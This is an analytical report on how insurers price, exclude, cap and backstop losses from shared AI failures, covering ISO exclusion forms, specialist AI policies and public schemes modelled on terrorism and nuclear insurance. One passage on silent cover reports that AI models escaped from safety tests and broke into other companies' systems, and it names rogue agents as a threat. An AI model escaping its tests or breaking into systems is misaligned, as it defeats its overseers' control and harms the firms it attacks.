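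Gallagher Re criticized current AI evaluations in a June 2026 report. It argued that developers designed benchmarks to compare performance on fixed tasks, and that a high score doesn't rule out invented answers or subtle failures in use (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*). Developers also tune their models to do well on the benchmarks, which inflates the scores. This tuning may also make the models more alike, so the tests could increase the correlation that insurers want to measure.

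Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's head of cyber security, raised a further problem after Anthropic gave only selected partners access to its Mythos model. In Rosanes (2026), *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, he says, "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced". Insurers would have to charge extra for uncertainty, even to customers whose systems are safe. The UK AI Security Institute had tested Mythos and published its findings, but Gallagher Re wanted insurers to have wider access. The objection is now somewhat weaker. Laux and colleagues report that Anthropic later released the model as Fable 5, which returned in July with new guardrails after the government-ordered shutdown.

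The two sides are closer than they first appear. Gallagher Re also wants more testing, with realistic inputs, deliberate attacks and repeated checks as models change. It mainly objects to benchmarks, and Trout and colleagues don't propose to price from benchmarks alone. Meanwhile, sellers are already pricing AI cover. S&P Global quotes the specialist seller Testudo as saying that it can produce a price within an hour from high-level facts about the customer's business, its AI application and its model provider.

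Expert judgment is a weaker substitute. Many underwriters in the Lloyd's Market Association survey said the questions were hard to answer because they often don't know whether a customer uses AI. They were still fairly confident about their customers, and only 18% of responses called existing safety procedures inadequate. Trout and colleagues cite another survey in which only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

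Scenarios have the same problem, because somebody has to choose how often each one happens. Suppose three providers have each operated for three years without a catastrophic failure. If the true rate were one failure per provider every 150 years, the chance of this record would be 94%. If it were one every 50 years, the chance would still be 83%. The record is therefore weak evidence for choosing between the two rates, but the expected cost of the failure is three times higher at the second rate.

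Better tests could reduce an insurer's uncertainty about how many customers one bad update would affect. The insurer could run the same inputs through many customers' systems before and after a provider's update, with their usual safeguards and human checks in place, and count how many fail together. It might learn that a bad update would affect 60 of its customers rather than 600, and so hold far less capital. It would still have to estimate how often a provider releases an update that bad.

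## AI exclusions, caps and specialist policies

An insurer can limit what it would pay for a shared AI failure even if it can't estimate how often one will happen. By late 2026, many American insurers had permission to exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies. Far fewer insurers were selling cover written for AI.

### AI losses under ordinary policies

Much of firms' AI cover is still "silent", meaning that it comes from policies that don't mention AI. For example, a cyber or property policy might pay when a logistics platform fails and disrupts a supply chain, and a directors' and officers' policy might cover a company if investors sue it for exaggerating what its AI can do (Jones Day, 2026).

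Insurers have mostly not charged for AI risks. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the broker Lockton Re's finding that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks".

Policyholders can't rely on silent cover either. In the summer of 2026, AI models escaped from safety tests and broke into other companies' systems. A review with input from about 700 security chiefs then advised checking how insurance policies define "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover damage by a rogue agent.

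### What the new exclusions remove

The most common AI exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that drafts standard wording for American insurers. They apply to general liability policies, which cover a business against claims that it injured someone, damaged property or caused "personal and advertising injury", such as libel.

Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add a form, CG 40 47, that removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI (wording reprinted in PropertyCasualty360, 2025). A narrower form, CG 40 48, removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. A third, CG 35 08, removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from separate policies for products and completed work.

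All three forms share the definition in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), which describes generative AI as a machine-based learning system that can "create content or responses". Gale (2025), in *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions*, notes that exclusions for generative AI would not necessarily apply to a biased hiring or lending program. But "responses" is vague, so an insurer could argue that a score for a job applicant is a response.

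General liability policies rarely cover purely financial losses, so CG 40 47 would not affect coverage for most of the shared failures in the earlier examples. Claims over double charges, false invoices and wrong tax returns would fall mainly on cyber and professional liability policies, or on technology errors and omissions (E&O) policies, which cover suppliers whose products cause their customers financial losses. An insurer could add CG 40 47 to every general liability policy it sells and still face the claims of 600 firms. CG 40 47 matters more for injury claims like those against OpenAI.

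The insurer W. R. Berkley has a much wider exclusion for directors' and officers' (D&O), errors and omissions (E&O) and fiduciary policies. According to Policyholder Pulse, the first of its four parts excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". The others exclude claims over statements about AI, breaches of AI laws, and demands to investigate AI risks. Big "I" quotes a Berkley exclusion that applies to use "by any person or entity", so a supplier's use of AI would trigger it. CSIS points out that because of the word "alleged", a claimant's accusation might be enough too.

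Berkley's definition of AI resembles one that governments agreed at the OECD for use in legislation, and Gale thinks even a statistical model might meet it. Frederick Mutual used a circular definition, "anything that uses artificial intelligence". Philadelphia Insurance, in a filing it later withdrew, defined generative AI as the content produced, not the tool that produces it. If one faulty model harmed two similar firms, only one of them could end up covered because their insurers define AI differently.

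### "Arising out of" AI

The words "arising out of" also appear in the reinsurance treaties behind the disputes over Dawson's Field and September 11. In both aggregation clauses and exclusions, a court has to decide how closely a loss must be linked to an earlier cause. Accepting a weak link groups more losses together under an aggregation clause, which may help or hurt the policyholder, but under an exclusion it always hurts the policyholder because fewer losses are covered.

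Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a building contractor that uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that CG 40 47 may apply when AI is only one contributing factor. Some insurers use even wider language. Dubose and Van Houten (2026), in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, quote one exclusion for claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI.

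If an English court applied the *Scott* test to an AI exclusion, it would require a significant link between the AI and the loss, so an insurer could not refuse a claim just because AI had drafted the contractor's invoice. But if a wall collapsed because AI miscalculated the load and a worker also laid the bricks badly, the court would generally apply the exclusion, and the contractor would have no cover.

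American courts usually resolve doubts about an exclusion against the insurer, as the New Jersey courts did for Merck, though some have read "arising out of" broadly even in exclusions.

One claim can raise both questions. Suppose a furniture company uses generative AI to write assembly instructions, and a mistake in them leads to 200 customer injuries costing $20,000 each. The company's policy has a $100,000 deductible per occurrence and a $5m limit, and it treats injuries arising out of one cause as one occurrence. It also excludes injuries arising out of generative AI.

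The insurer pays nothing if the court accepts a loose link in both the grouping clause and the exclusion, or requires a close link in both. A loose link makes the injuries one $4m loss, which the exclusion then removes. Requiring a close link may stop the exclusion from applying, but it leaves each injury as a separate loss below the deductible. The company recovers $3.9m only if the court reads the grouping clause widely and the exclusion narrowly. It might try to group the injuries by its own decision to publish the instructions unchecked, but the insurer would reply that the injuries still arose out of the AI that wrote the instructions.

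An insurer could have the same trouble with its reinsurer. If its treaty groups losses by originating cause and also excludes AI, the insurer can combine 600 losses only by arguing that the faulty model caused them all, which supports the reinsurer's argument that the exclusion applies.

### How many insurers use the exclusions

Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, searched state filings for generative AI exclusions. Rosanes (2026) reports that it found 4,078 records by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and that 2,369 were already in force. The records count filings rather than policies, and an insurer that filed three forms in 40 states could account for 120 of them. The article's title, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, therefore slightly overstates the evidence. The article does show that five large insurers (Berkley, Chubb, Travelers,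 Berkshire Hathaway and AIG) had filed to use the ISO forms or their own versions by April.

According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests, and PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most.

An insurer that files an exclusion does not have to use it. AIG has the option but says it has no current plans to use it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer, told Jergler (2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*) that she did not expect insurers' use of the exclusions to become clear until customers began renewing their policies. A co-founder of Testudo predicted in 2025 that 95% of insurers would use the ISO exclusions immediately, but Testudo sells the cover that customers would then need.

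Competition may slow the adoption of AI exclusions. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* argues that insurers are reluctant to exclude AI because the liability market is softening, which means they are competing harder for customers. Yet the number of exclusion forms is still growing. CSIS reports that ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

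### The argument over broad exclusions

Insurers mainly fear losses whose size they can't estimate. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that what they can't afford is a provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Single losses also vary enormously. CSIS contrasts the C$812 that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline with Anthropic's $1.5bn copyright settlement. Excluding AI first is also practical, because an insurer can restore cover once it understands the risk but can't withdraw it after a loss has happened.

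In October 2026, however, John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). He noted that there had been very few claims so far and wanted to better understand how the risks aggregate. His colleague Nick Studer said that where AI is part of an existing risk, it will be "impossible to unbundle" from the causes of a loss.

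Marsh makes money by arranging cover, so it has a commercial reason to oppose exclusions. Studer's point is still good, as the contractor's estimate shows. Doyle's point about claims is weaker, because a few years of low claims provide little evidence about rare failures.

A broad exclusion removes far more than the losses insurers fear. If one shop's chatbot libels a customer, an insurer can pool that loss with thousands of unrelated ones, but CG 40 47 would exclude it along with a failure that hits every user of a model. An exclusion limited to failures at a provider would fit the concern better, and Leung and colleagues expect insurers to try such exclusions, or lower limits for shared failures, before any public scheme appears. The insurer would then have to define a provider failure and show that each loss came from one. Under a broad exclusion, the dispute would instead be over whether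 AI contributed to the loss at all.

### What specialist policies cover

Sellers of specialist AI cover disagree about what should trigger payment and which customers to accept.

| Cover | What triggers payment | Limits and restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | An AI system performs worse than an agreed measure | A separate limit for each guarantee |
| Armilla | Liability for model errors and agent failures, including invented answers | Up to $25m per customer |
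| AIUC (Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company) | Liability for an agent's invented answers, infringement or data leaks | Up to $50m per customer, linked to an AIUC audit |
| Testudo | A legal claim over AI outputs, made during the policy period | No AI developers or vendors |
| AXA XL's cyber endorsement | Poisoned data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only a firm's own generative models |

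Since 2018, Munich Re has sold aiSure, which backs the performance guarantees that sellers of AI tools give their customers. For example, a seller might guarantee that its mortgage-screening tool will misjudge no more than 2% of applications. If the measured rate is 3%, the guarantee pays, and nobody has to work out why the tool got worse or how many events there were. But an average can hide a serious fault. A hiring tool could meet its target for overall accuracy while treating older applicants unfairly.

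AXA XL's endorsement does not cover firms that use somebody else's service, such as ChatGPT, according to CSIS. These firms are the most exposed to a provider's failure, but an underwriter can't inspect a model that its customer didn't build. Testudo, by contrast, expects to sell mostly to firms that build a vendor's AI into their operations, and turns away developers, vendors and firms that customise foundation models, according to Big "I". A shared failure would therefore cause much larger losses in a portfolio like Testudo's than in one like AXA XL's.

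Some general insurers now include affirmative AI cover in existing policies. CFC added it to seven product lines in June 2026, and Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) reports that Beazley confirmed it in September for its cyber and technology E&O policies.

The specialist limits are small beside the largest developers' liabilities. CSIS reports that OpenAI has secured up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks, and that Anthropic is paying its copyright settlement from its own funds. But the limits can add up across customers. An insurer that sold 100 policies with AIUC's maximum limit of $50m could owe $5bn if all 100 customers relied on the same provider.

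Sellers say little in public about that possibility. Leung and colleagues coded AIUC's policy as silent on dependence on a shared foundation model, so a single customer's claim would depend on the contract's wording. Munich Re's product gives the insurer some protection. The premium rises with usage, each guarantee has its own limit, and regular reports could reveal a cluster of failing systems early. But none of this caps what Munich Re would pay if one bad update pushed hundreds of systems below their targets.

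### Coding 55 threats against 26 products

To map which AI losses the market covers, Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats, such as invented answers, deepfake fraud and rogue agents, with 26 insurance products as of May 2026. Fourteen of the products offer AI cover, six are ordinary lines such as cyber insurance, and six are exclusions that insurers have filed or probably will. For each of the 1,430 pairs, three people independently judged whether the public evidence showed affirmative cover, silent cover, an exclusion or no position.

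The paper identifies a position in only 461 combinations. Of these, 243 (52.7%) were affirmative, 127 silent and 91 excluded. Eight products affirmatively covered answers invented by AI, but none affirmatively covered "shadow AI", which is employees' use of AI without their employer's approval.

The main weakness is that the coding relies on public statements, not signed contracts. If a seller's web page named invented answers, the researchers coded them as covered, even though the contract might remove most of that cover. Leung and colleagues therefore call the affirmative share an upper bound. The method also favours vague promises. AIUC, which advertises cover for agent failures in general, has 44 affirmative codes, while aiSure has 12 because its trigger is precise.

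Exclusions could easily have made up a larger share of the count. The researchers coded 39 threats as excluded by Berkley's wording but only three as excluded by the ISO forms, because they counted only the threats that the published wording directly captured. Reading the ISO forms as broadly as Berkley's could have added up to 36 exclusions and lowered the affirmative share to about 49%. The count also gives a niche policy the same weight as a form that any American insurer can adopt.

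CSIS reproduces a table that compares 14 types of AI risk with eight standard lines of insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This gives a much bleaker impression, but many of the exclusions reflect how firms buy separate policies for different risks. An employment policy doesn't pay for a patent dispute, whether or not AI is involved.

### Ways to bound a shared failure

An insurer that keeps some AI cover has several ways to limit what a shared failure could cost.

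| Tool | What it bounds | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Per-event limit | The payment for each event | How many events there are |
| Annual limit | A customer's total for the year | How many customers claim |
| AI sublimit | The part of a policy available for AI losses | Whether a loss is an AI loss |
| Cap per provider | The total exposed to one provider | Which provider each customer really depends on |
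| Batch clause | The number of limits one defect can use | Whether two faults are the same defect |
| Named perils | The kinds of failure that count | New kinds of failure, and how to classify mixed ones |
| Payment for a measured outage | The payment per hour of downtime | How far the payment differs from the real loss |

Suppose an insurer insures 600 firms that depend on one AI provider, and each policy pays up to $2m per event, with no deductible. A fault in the provider's model causes three incidents at each firm during the year, and each incident costs $2m. The insurer owes $1.2bn if each firm's incidents count as one event and $3.6bn if they count as three.

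An annual limit of $3m per firm would cap the total for all 600 firms at $1.8bn, however anyone counts the events. This is the simplest protection against a dispute over aggregation, but the insurer must still be able to pay all 600 limits in full at once.

A sublimit is a lower limit for one kind of loss. If the insurer pays no more than $250,000 a year for AI losses at each firm, its total falls to $150m. Each firm then has a strong reason to blame something other than AI, because it may collect $3m if it can persuade a court that its own employee caused the incidents. A sublimit raises the same question of cause as an exclusion, but a firm that loses the argument can still collect up to $250,000.

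A batch clause would treat the three incidents at each firm as one event if they came from the same defect, and limit the total to $1.2bn. It would not combine the losses of different firms, because each has its own policy. If the provider had released a new version between incidents, a firm could argue that the later ones came from a different defect.

A cap on exposure to one provider applies across policies. The insurer could limit the AI sublimits that depend on any one provider to a total of $100m, which would let it accept 400 of the 600 firms. It would need an up-to-date record of which models its customers use. Alternatively, the insurer could write the cap into its contracts, so that all 600 firms share $100m if the provider fails. Each would then receive about two-thirds of its $250,000 sublimit. The insurer would know its maximum loss, but no customer would know what its cover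 was worth until everyone else had claimed, and the parties would again need to define a single failure.

A named-perils policy covers only the causes of loss it lists, so it may pay a deployer nothing for an AI failure. For example, a policy limited to outages and break-ins would not cover losses from a model that kept running but gave wrong answers.

The last tool is a policy that pays a preset amount, whatever the customer lost. Suppose it pays $10,000 for each hour a provider's service is down after the first four, up to $200,000 a year. A 14-hour outage pays every customer $100,000, including one that lost $30,000 and one that lost $400,000. Insurers call the risk of such a mismatch between payout and loss basis risk. In return, nobody has to prove what an outage cost, and the insurer knows that its 600 customers can't cost it more than $120m a year.

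The parties still have to agree on what one outage is. If the service fails for three hours, returns for twenty minutes and then fails for another three, a policy that counts two outages pays nothing, because neither lasted more than four hours. A policy that counts one outage with six hours of downtime pays each customer $20,000.

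## When a loss is called systemic, and who then pays

Caps and exclusions limit what an insurer pays for a shared failure and leave its customers with the rest. If the rest is large enough, customers and insurers may ask the government to help, usually arguing that the loss is "systemic", a word with at least three meanings.

### Three meanings of "systemic"

"Systemic" can describe a loss that many policyholders suffer because they depend on the same thing, or one that threatens insurers' solvency and therefore their ability to pay claims.

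The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in yet another sense. It applies the term to the most capable general-purpose AI models, whose failures or misuse could spread widely and seriously affect the EU market, public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, so the term can apply to a model before anyone has suffered a loss.

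A loss can easily meet one definition but not another. The second and third examples below are invented, and in both the insurer has $500m of capital.

| Example | Shared by many policyholders? | Threatens an insurer's solvency? | "Systemic risk" under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 | Yes | No | No, it involved ordinary software |
| A biased hiring model costs 600 employers $600m, and one insurer covers them all | Yes | Yes | No, the model does only one job |
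| A fire at one factory costs the same insurer $700m | No | Yes | No |
| A developer releases a very capable general-purpose model that has harmed nobody | No | No | Yes |

If ten such insurers had shared the employers' claims equally, each would have paid $60m and survived. So the second meaning depends on both what went wrong and who insured the firms. The Cyber Monitoring Centre uses the word even more loosely. It called the Jaguar Land Rover attack systemic, although the attackers broke into only one company.

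None of these labels by itself entitles anyone to public money. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but creates no fund for victims. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for harm from AI but, according to CSIS, formally withdrew it in 2025.

### Can insurers cover a shared AI failure?

The insurance industry often uses nine criteria to judge whether private insurers can cover a risk. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published them in 1982. The table applies the criteria to a faulty update at one AI provider that costs each of 600 deployers $1m.

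| Criterion | Question | Answer for the faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Do losses happen by chance? | Yes for each deployer, but they all happen together |
| Maximum possible loss | Could the insurer survive the worst case? | Only if it limits its exposure to each provider |
| Average loss | Can it estimate the usual size of a loss? | Roughly for an outage, poorly for wrong answers |
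| Loss frequency | Can it estimate how often losses happen? | Not yet |
| Information asymmetry | Do others know much more about the risk than the insurer does? | Yes, especially the provider |
| Premium | Will customers pay enough? | Perhaps, if the insurer pools the risk with unrelated ones |
| Cover limits | Can both sides accept the limits? | Yes for one firm, but with more difficulty for hundreds |
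| Public policy | Does the cover fit society's values? | Mostly |
| Law | Is the cover legal? | Mostly, though some countries don't allow insurance against fines |

CSIS reports that the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, applied the same criteria to generative AI in general and found three clear failures, five serious difficulties and one pass. CSIS's report names maximum possible loss and information asymmetry as two of the failures, but it gives the third as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another.

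CSIS's evidence on average loss ranges from Air Canada's small refund to Anthropic's copyright settlement. This evidence is weaker than it looks because these losses would fall under different kinds of policy, and large losses under one kind don't stop insurers from covering smaller losses under another.

Independence of losses is the hardest criterion for a shared failure to meet, though Berliner's list doesn't include it separately. Leung and colleagues make it a criterion of its own in their shorter version of the list, and Trout and colleagues and CSIS both warn about losses that happen together. A faulty update plainly fails this criterion. Hurricanes fail it too, but reinsurers cover them by holding more capital and pooling them with other risks, so failing it makes cover expensive but not impossible.

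CSIS considers information asymmetry the most fundamental problem, because it leads to adverse selection (the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy) and moral hazard. It wants independent organisations to verify how firms use AI. That would help with a deployer's own mistakes, but a deployer may know as little as its insurer about whether the next update is safe. The verifier would have to examine the provider to assess the risk of a shared failure.

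Leung and colleagues suggest asking which of these obstacles a proposed scheme would remove. A government guarantee reduces the maximum loss that private insurers face, but it doesn't help them estimate how often a provider will fail.

### The American terrorism scheme

Before the September 11 attacks, American insurers normally included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) puts the insured losses from the attacks at about $60bn in current dollars. Insurers then pulled back from terrorism cover, and many lenders would not finance buildings without it. A survey by the Real Estate Roundtable, a lobby group, found that more than $15bn of property deals stalled or collapsed over the next 14 months (*Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance*, 2026).

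The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer terrorism cover in commercial policies. The government reimburses part of what they pay for an event, but only if the Treasury Secretary certifies it as an act of terrorism after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security.

The *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* (U.S. Congress, 2002) lets the Secretary certify an act only if it was violent or dangerous and caused damage in the United States, with exceptions for places such as American airliners and diplomatic missions abroad. The perpetrators must have been trying to coerce the American public or government, and insured losses must exceed $5m. The Secretary can't delegate the decision, and no court can review it.

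The government pays nothing unless certified acts cost insurers more than $200m in a year. Each insurer then bears a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums from the eligible lines of business, and the government pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1bn of eligible premiums and $700m in claims would bear the first $200m, and the government would reimburse $400m of the remaining $500m. If the industry's losses for the year pass $100bn, neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles owe anything for the excess.

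The Treasury later recovers money through a surcharge on commercial policies. Under the 2025 figures, if total insured losses were below about $53.3bn, it would have to collect 140% of what it had paid, so a federal payment of $4bn would lead to $5.6bn in surcharges. Trout and colleagues call the scheme a "straight subsidy", which is only partly fair. Insurers pay nothing in advance for the guarantee, but after most attacks policyholders across the country would repay the government more than it had paid out.

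The scheme mostly avoids the problem of counting events, because its deductible, its $200m threshold and its $100bn cap all apply to a whole year. Counting September 11 as one act or two would have made little difference to the federal payment. Counting could matter for a series of small attacks, however. If a group bombed 60 shops and each bombing cost insurers $4m, every bombing would fall below the minimum loss for a separate act. Counted as a single act, they would have cost $240m, enough to pass both that minimum and the $200m threshold.

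No Treasury Secretary has ever certified an attack, not even the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. The scheme began as a three-year measure, but Congress has extended it four times and it now expires at the end of 2027. The House of Representatives voted in June 2026 to extend it to the end of 2034. The Senate did the same in September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). But the House bill would also raise the $5m threshold to $10m from 2029, so the two chambers still have to agree on one text.

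An accidental AI failure could not qualify under this scheme, because nobody would have been trying to coerce anyone. A cyberattack might qualify if it met all the other conditions, because the Treasury confirmed in 2016 that the scheme includes cyber liability insurance. NotPetya might not have met them, because the attackers were targeting Ukraine. The scheme also excludes professional liability insurance, which would cover many claims over bad AI advice. *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* (Hermann, 2026) questions whether the scheme could realistically work even for catastrophic cyberterrorism.

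### Nuclear accidents and Britain's Pool Re

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs liability for American nuclear accidents, has a much simpler trigger. The Department of Energy's contracting rules (*950.7002 Definitions*) repeat the Act's definition of a nuclear incident, which is any occurrence in the United States that causes injury, illness, death, property damage or loss of use through the hazardous properties of nuclear material. Motive doesn't matter, there is no minimum loss, and no official has to declare that an incident has happened.

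The Environmental Law Reporter's *Atomic Energy Act (including the Price-Anderson Act)* describes a separate category for the worst nuclear accidents, the "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", in which operators may have to give up some of their usual legal defences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether a reactor accident belongs in this category, and its decision is final. It decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did not qualify.

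The NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that owners must buy $500m of private insurance for each reactor site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all reactors in the country's insurance pool owe up to $158m per reactor, wherever the accident happened. With 95 reactors, that comes to about $15bn. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) adds that a 5% surcharge can raise the total, including the private insurance, to about $16.3bn, and that the law caps the industry's liability for one incident at that amount.

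Both CSIS and Trout and colleagues describe a further layer in which the government pays, but this payment is less certain than their descriptions suggest. The NRC says that if the industry's money ran out, Congress would have to decide whether more disaster relief was needed, so any further compensation for victims would depend on a future vote.

Britain set up Pool Re in 1993, after Irish Republican Army bombs in the City of London had driven reinsurers out of the terrorism market. Insurers own it and pay premiums into it, and the Treasury promises to fund claims that exceed its reserves. The Treasury also decides whether to certify an attack as terrorism. If it refuses, insurers can appeal to a tribunal, which they cannot do under the American scheme. CSIS notes that Pool Re has covered physical damage from cyber terrorism since 2018. Like the American scheme, it would not cover an accidental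 failure.

### A ruling or a declaration

Courts might take years to settle a question that an official can settle in weeks. The appeals court ruled on the number of occurrences at the World Trade Center five years after the attacks, and the English High Court ruled on the reinsurers' version of the dispute twelve years after them. WRBC waited until 2026 for a ruling on conferences cancelled in 2020. An insurer that needs money to pay thousands of claims may become insolvent before a court rules in its favor.

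But officials can also delay. In 2015, Congress told the Treasury to write rules for the certification process, including a timeline. IA Magazine's *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization* (2026) reports that the House bill would add a public notice with a 30-day deadline. A quick decision might also be a poor one. Courts hear both sides, give reasons and usually allow an appeal, whereas the Treasury Secretary can, without hearing either side, make a final decision that commits the Treasury's own money.

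A certificate determines only whether the public scheme applies. If the Secretary certified a coordinated attack on two cities as one act of terrorism, it might still count as two events under an insurer's private reinsurance treaty. The parties could avoid that by defining a certified act as one event in the treaty. But a private payment would then depend on a decision that neither party controls, and that the Secretary made with public spending in mind.

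### Proposals for an AI backstop

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses in stages. The government would first collect data on AI incidents, because it needs to know what AI failures cost to set a sensible size for its guarantee. CSIS prefers the layered cover of the Price-Anderson Act to the terrorism scheme, so that insurers and developers still lose money when something goes wrong. It takes its figures from a sketch by Trout and colleagues, in which private insurance provides about $500m of cover, an industry pool provides the next layer, in the low tens of billions of dollars, and the government covers losses above that.

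Under those figures, the 600 deployers' $600m loss would use up the private layer and take $100m from the pool. The government would pay nothing, and it would have paid nothing for NotPetya, which cost insurers about $3bn. The public layer would therefore cover only a failure far larger than any that technology insurers have yet faced.

It is less clear who would pay into the industry pool. Nuclear operators can raise $15bn because 95 reactors each contribute a modest share. If the three largest AI providers had to raise the same sum equally, each would owe $5bn, and one of them would probably be the firm whose model had just failed. Including thousands of deployers would spread the cost but make the pool much harder to run. CSIS accepts that an AI scheme would need a new way to divide losses between providers and their customers.

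CSIS also wants the law to state in advance which foundation-model failures qualify, how large the combined losses must be and who certifies them. A threshold for combined losses requires a rule for combining them, so Congress would have to write something very like an aggregation clause. It could copy the terrorism scheme and add up all qualifying losses in a year, but it would still have to define a qualifying loss.

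Trout and colleagues see the government as already society's insurer of last resort, because it can't credibly promise to refuse help after a disaster. They argue that it should set its terms beforehand. In return for a guarantee, it could demand premiums, better security and more openness from developers. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of dangerous capabilities, which no private tester could produce.

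They also suggest that AI developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators did with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Its members would have a reason to inspect one another and to fund safety research together. A law could also make the other developers pay when the one responsible for a catastrophe goes bankrupt.

Trout had earlier proposed a compulsory version in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). Developers would have to buy protection from the government, which would set each developer's fee by surveying experts, including the developers themselves, about the risk. The fees could reward safer developers, which a free guarantee can't do. But the experts would be estimating the chance of something that has never happened, and a developer might reasonably object to paying billions based on a survey.

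Other proposals would make private insurance compulsory. CSIS reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators do. A requirement would stop the safest firms from opting out and leaving insurers with the riskiest ones, but it wouldn't increase the amount of cover available. OpenAI reportedly has $300m of cover, well below the $500m that a nuclear site must carry, so AI companies might be unable to comply with a law that required much more.

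In March 2026, four Chinese government bodies issued guidelines for insuring priority technologies, including AI. The guidelines call for a national system of risk reserves, with pilot zones in three regions. They are meant to speed up the use of these technologies, whereas Bengio mainly wants insurers to make developers more careful.

### Would a backstop make developers careless?

A firm that expects someone else to pay for a disaster has less reason to prevent one. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the American terrorism scheme has had this effect. They reply that expecting a bailout already weakens the incentive to prevent disasters, and that layers of private money with risk-based premiums would strengthen it. This is a good argument for charging developers, but it gives little support to any scheme that sets the charge too low or lets it become a formality.

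The effect also depends on who would otherwise have paid. OpenAI's standard business terms, as CSIS quotes them, limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Suppose 600 customers of a provider with such terms each paid it $50,000 over a year and then lost $1m. They could recover at most $30m of their $600m in losses from the provider. A public fund that covered the other $570m would hardly change the provider's incentives, because the provider never owed that money. The fund would mainly help the customers and their insurers, who might then take less care over which provider they relied on.

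A liability cap is more worrying when a failure injures outsiders, who haven't signed the provider's contract and can sue the provider for everything they lost. Under a cap like the nuclear industry's, a developer would have no financial reason to prevent catastrophic losses above the limit. Trout and colleagues mention one remedy, law professor Gabriel Weil's proposal to expand punitive damages after near misses. A developer would then have to pay for the risk it took, while it still had the money.

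### Who would decide what qualifies?

Whether to certify an AI catastrophe would be a political decision for any official. Certifying that an American company's model had failed catastrophically could damage an industry the government wanted to promote, while refusing might ruin insurers that had relied on the scheme. CSIS thinks a precise definition would help. It warns that without one, lawsuits over the trigger could take up the programme's first decade, and cites Merck's long dispute over the war exclusion.

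The terrorism scheme avoids such lawsuits by barring courts from reviewing the Secretary's decision, so an insurer that is wrongly refused cannot appeal. Pool Re's tribunal seems a better model. An expert body could apply a published definition quickly, and insurers could challenge a refusal without years of litigation in the ordinary courts.

Diffuse harm is a harder problem. CSIS points out that officials know where every reactor is and that one regulator supervises them all. AI models are part of millions of business processes, in firms with no common regulator. An outage leaves records that everyone can check. But if a model has underrated older job applicants for 18 months, somebody would have to decide which rejections it caused before anyone could tell whether the losses had reached the threshold.

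A first scheme could reasonably cover only failures with a clear record, such as outages and withdrawn updates. It would leave out slow failures, which are also the least likely to be covered by private treaties with time limits.

### Can insurers regulate AI safety?

Some scholars think no backstop is needed. According to CSIS, the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a specialist market to develop, as one did for cyber risks. CSIS answers that if they are right, a backstop would cost nothing because it would never pay out.

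A free guarantee can change what firms do even if nobody ever claims on it, and it can discourage private alternatives. Congress intended the terrorism insurance scheme to give insurers three years to develop their own solution. The Congressional Research Service finds little sign that they have done so in more than two decades, although insurers collected an estimated $68.3bn in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2023.

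Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt the more basic claim that insurers make their customers safer. According to CSIS's summary of their 2025 study of cyber insurance, insurers competed by offering lower prices and broader cover, asked for shallow security measures and enforced them inconsistently. Insurers also arguably helped to finance the criminals by reimbursing ransom payments.

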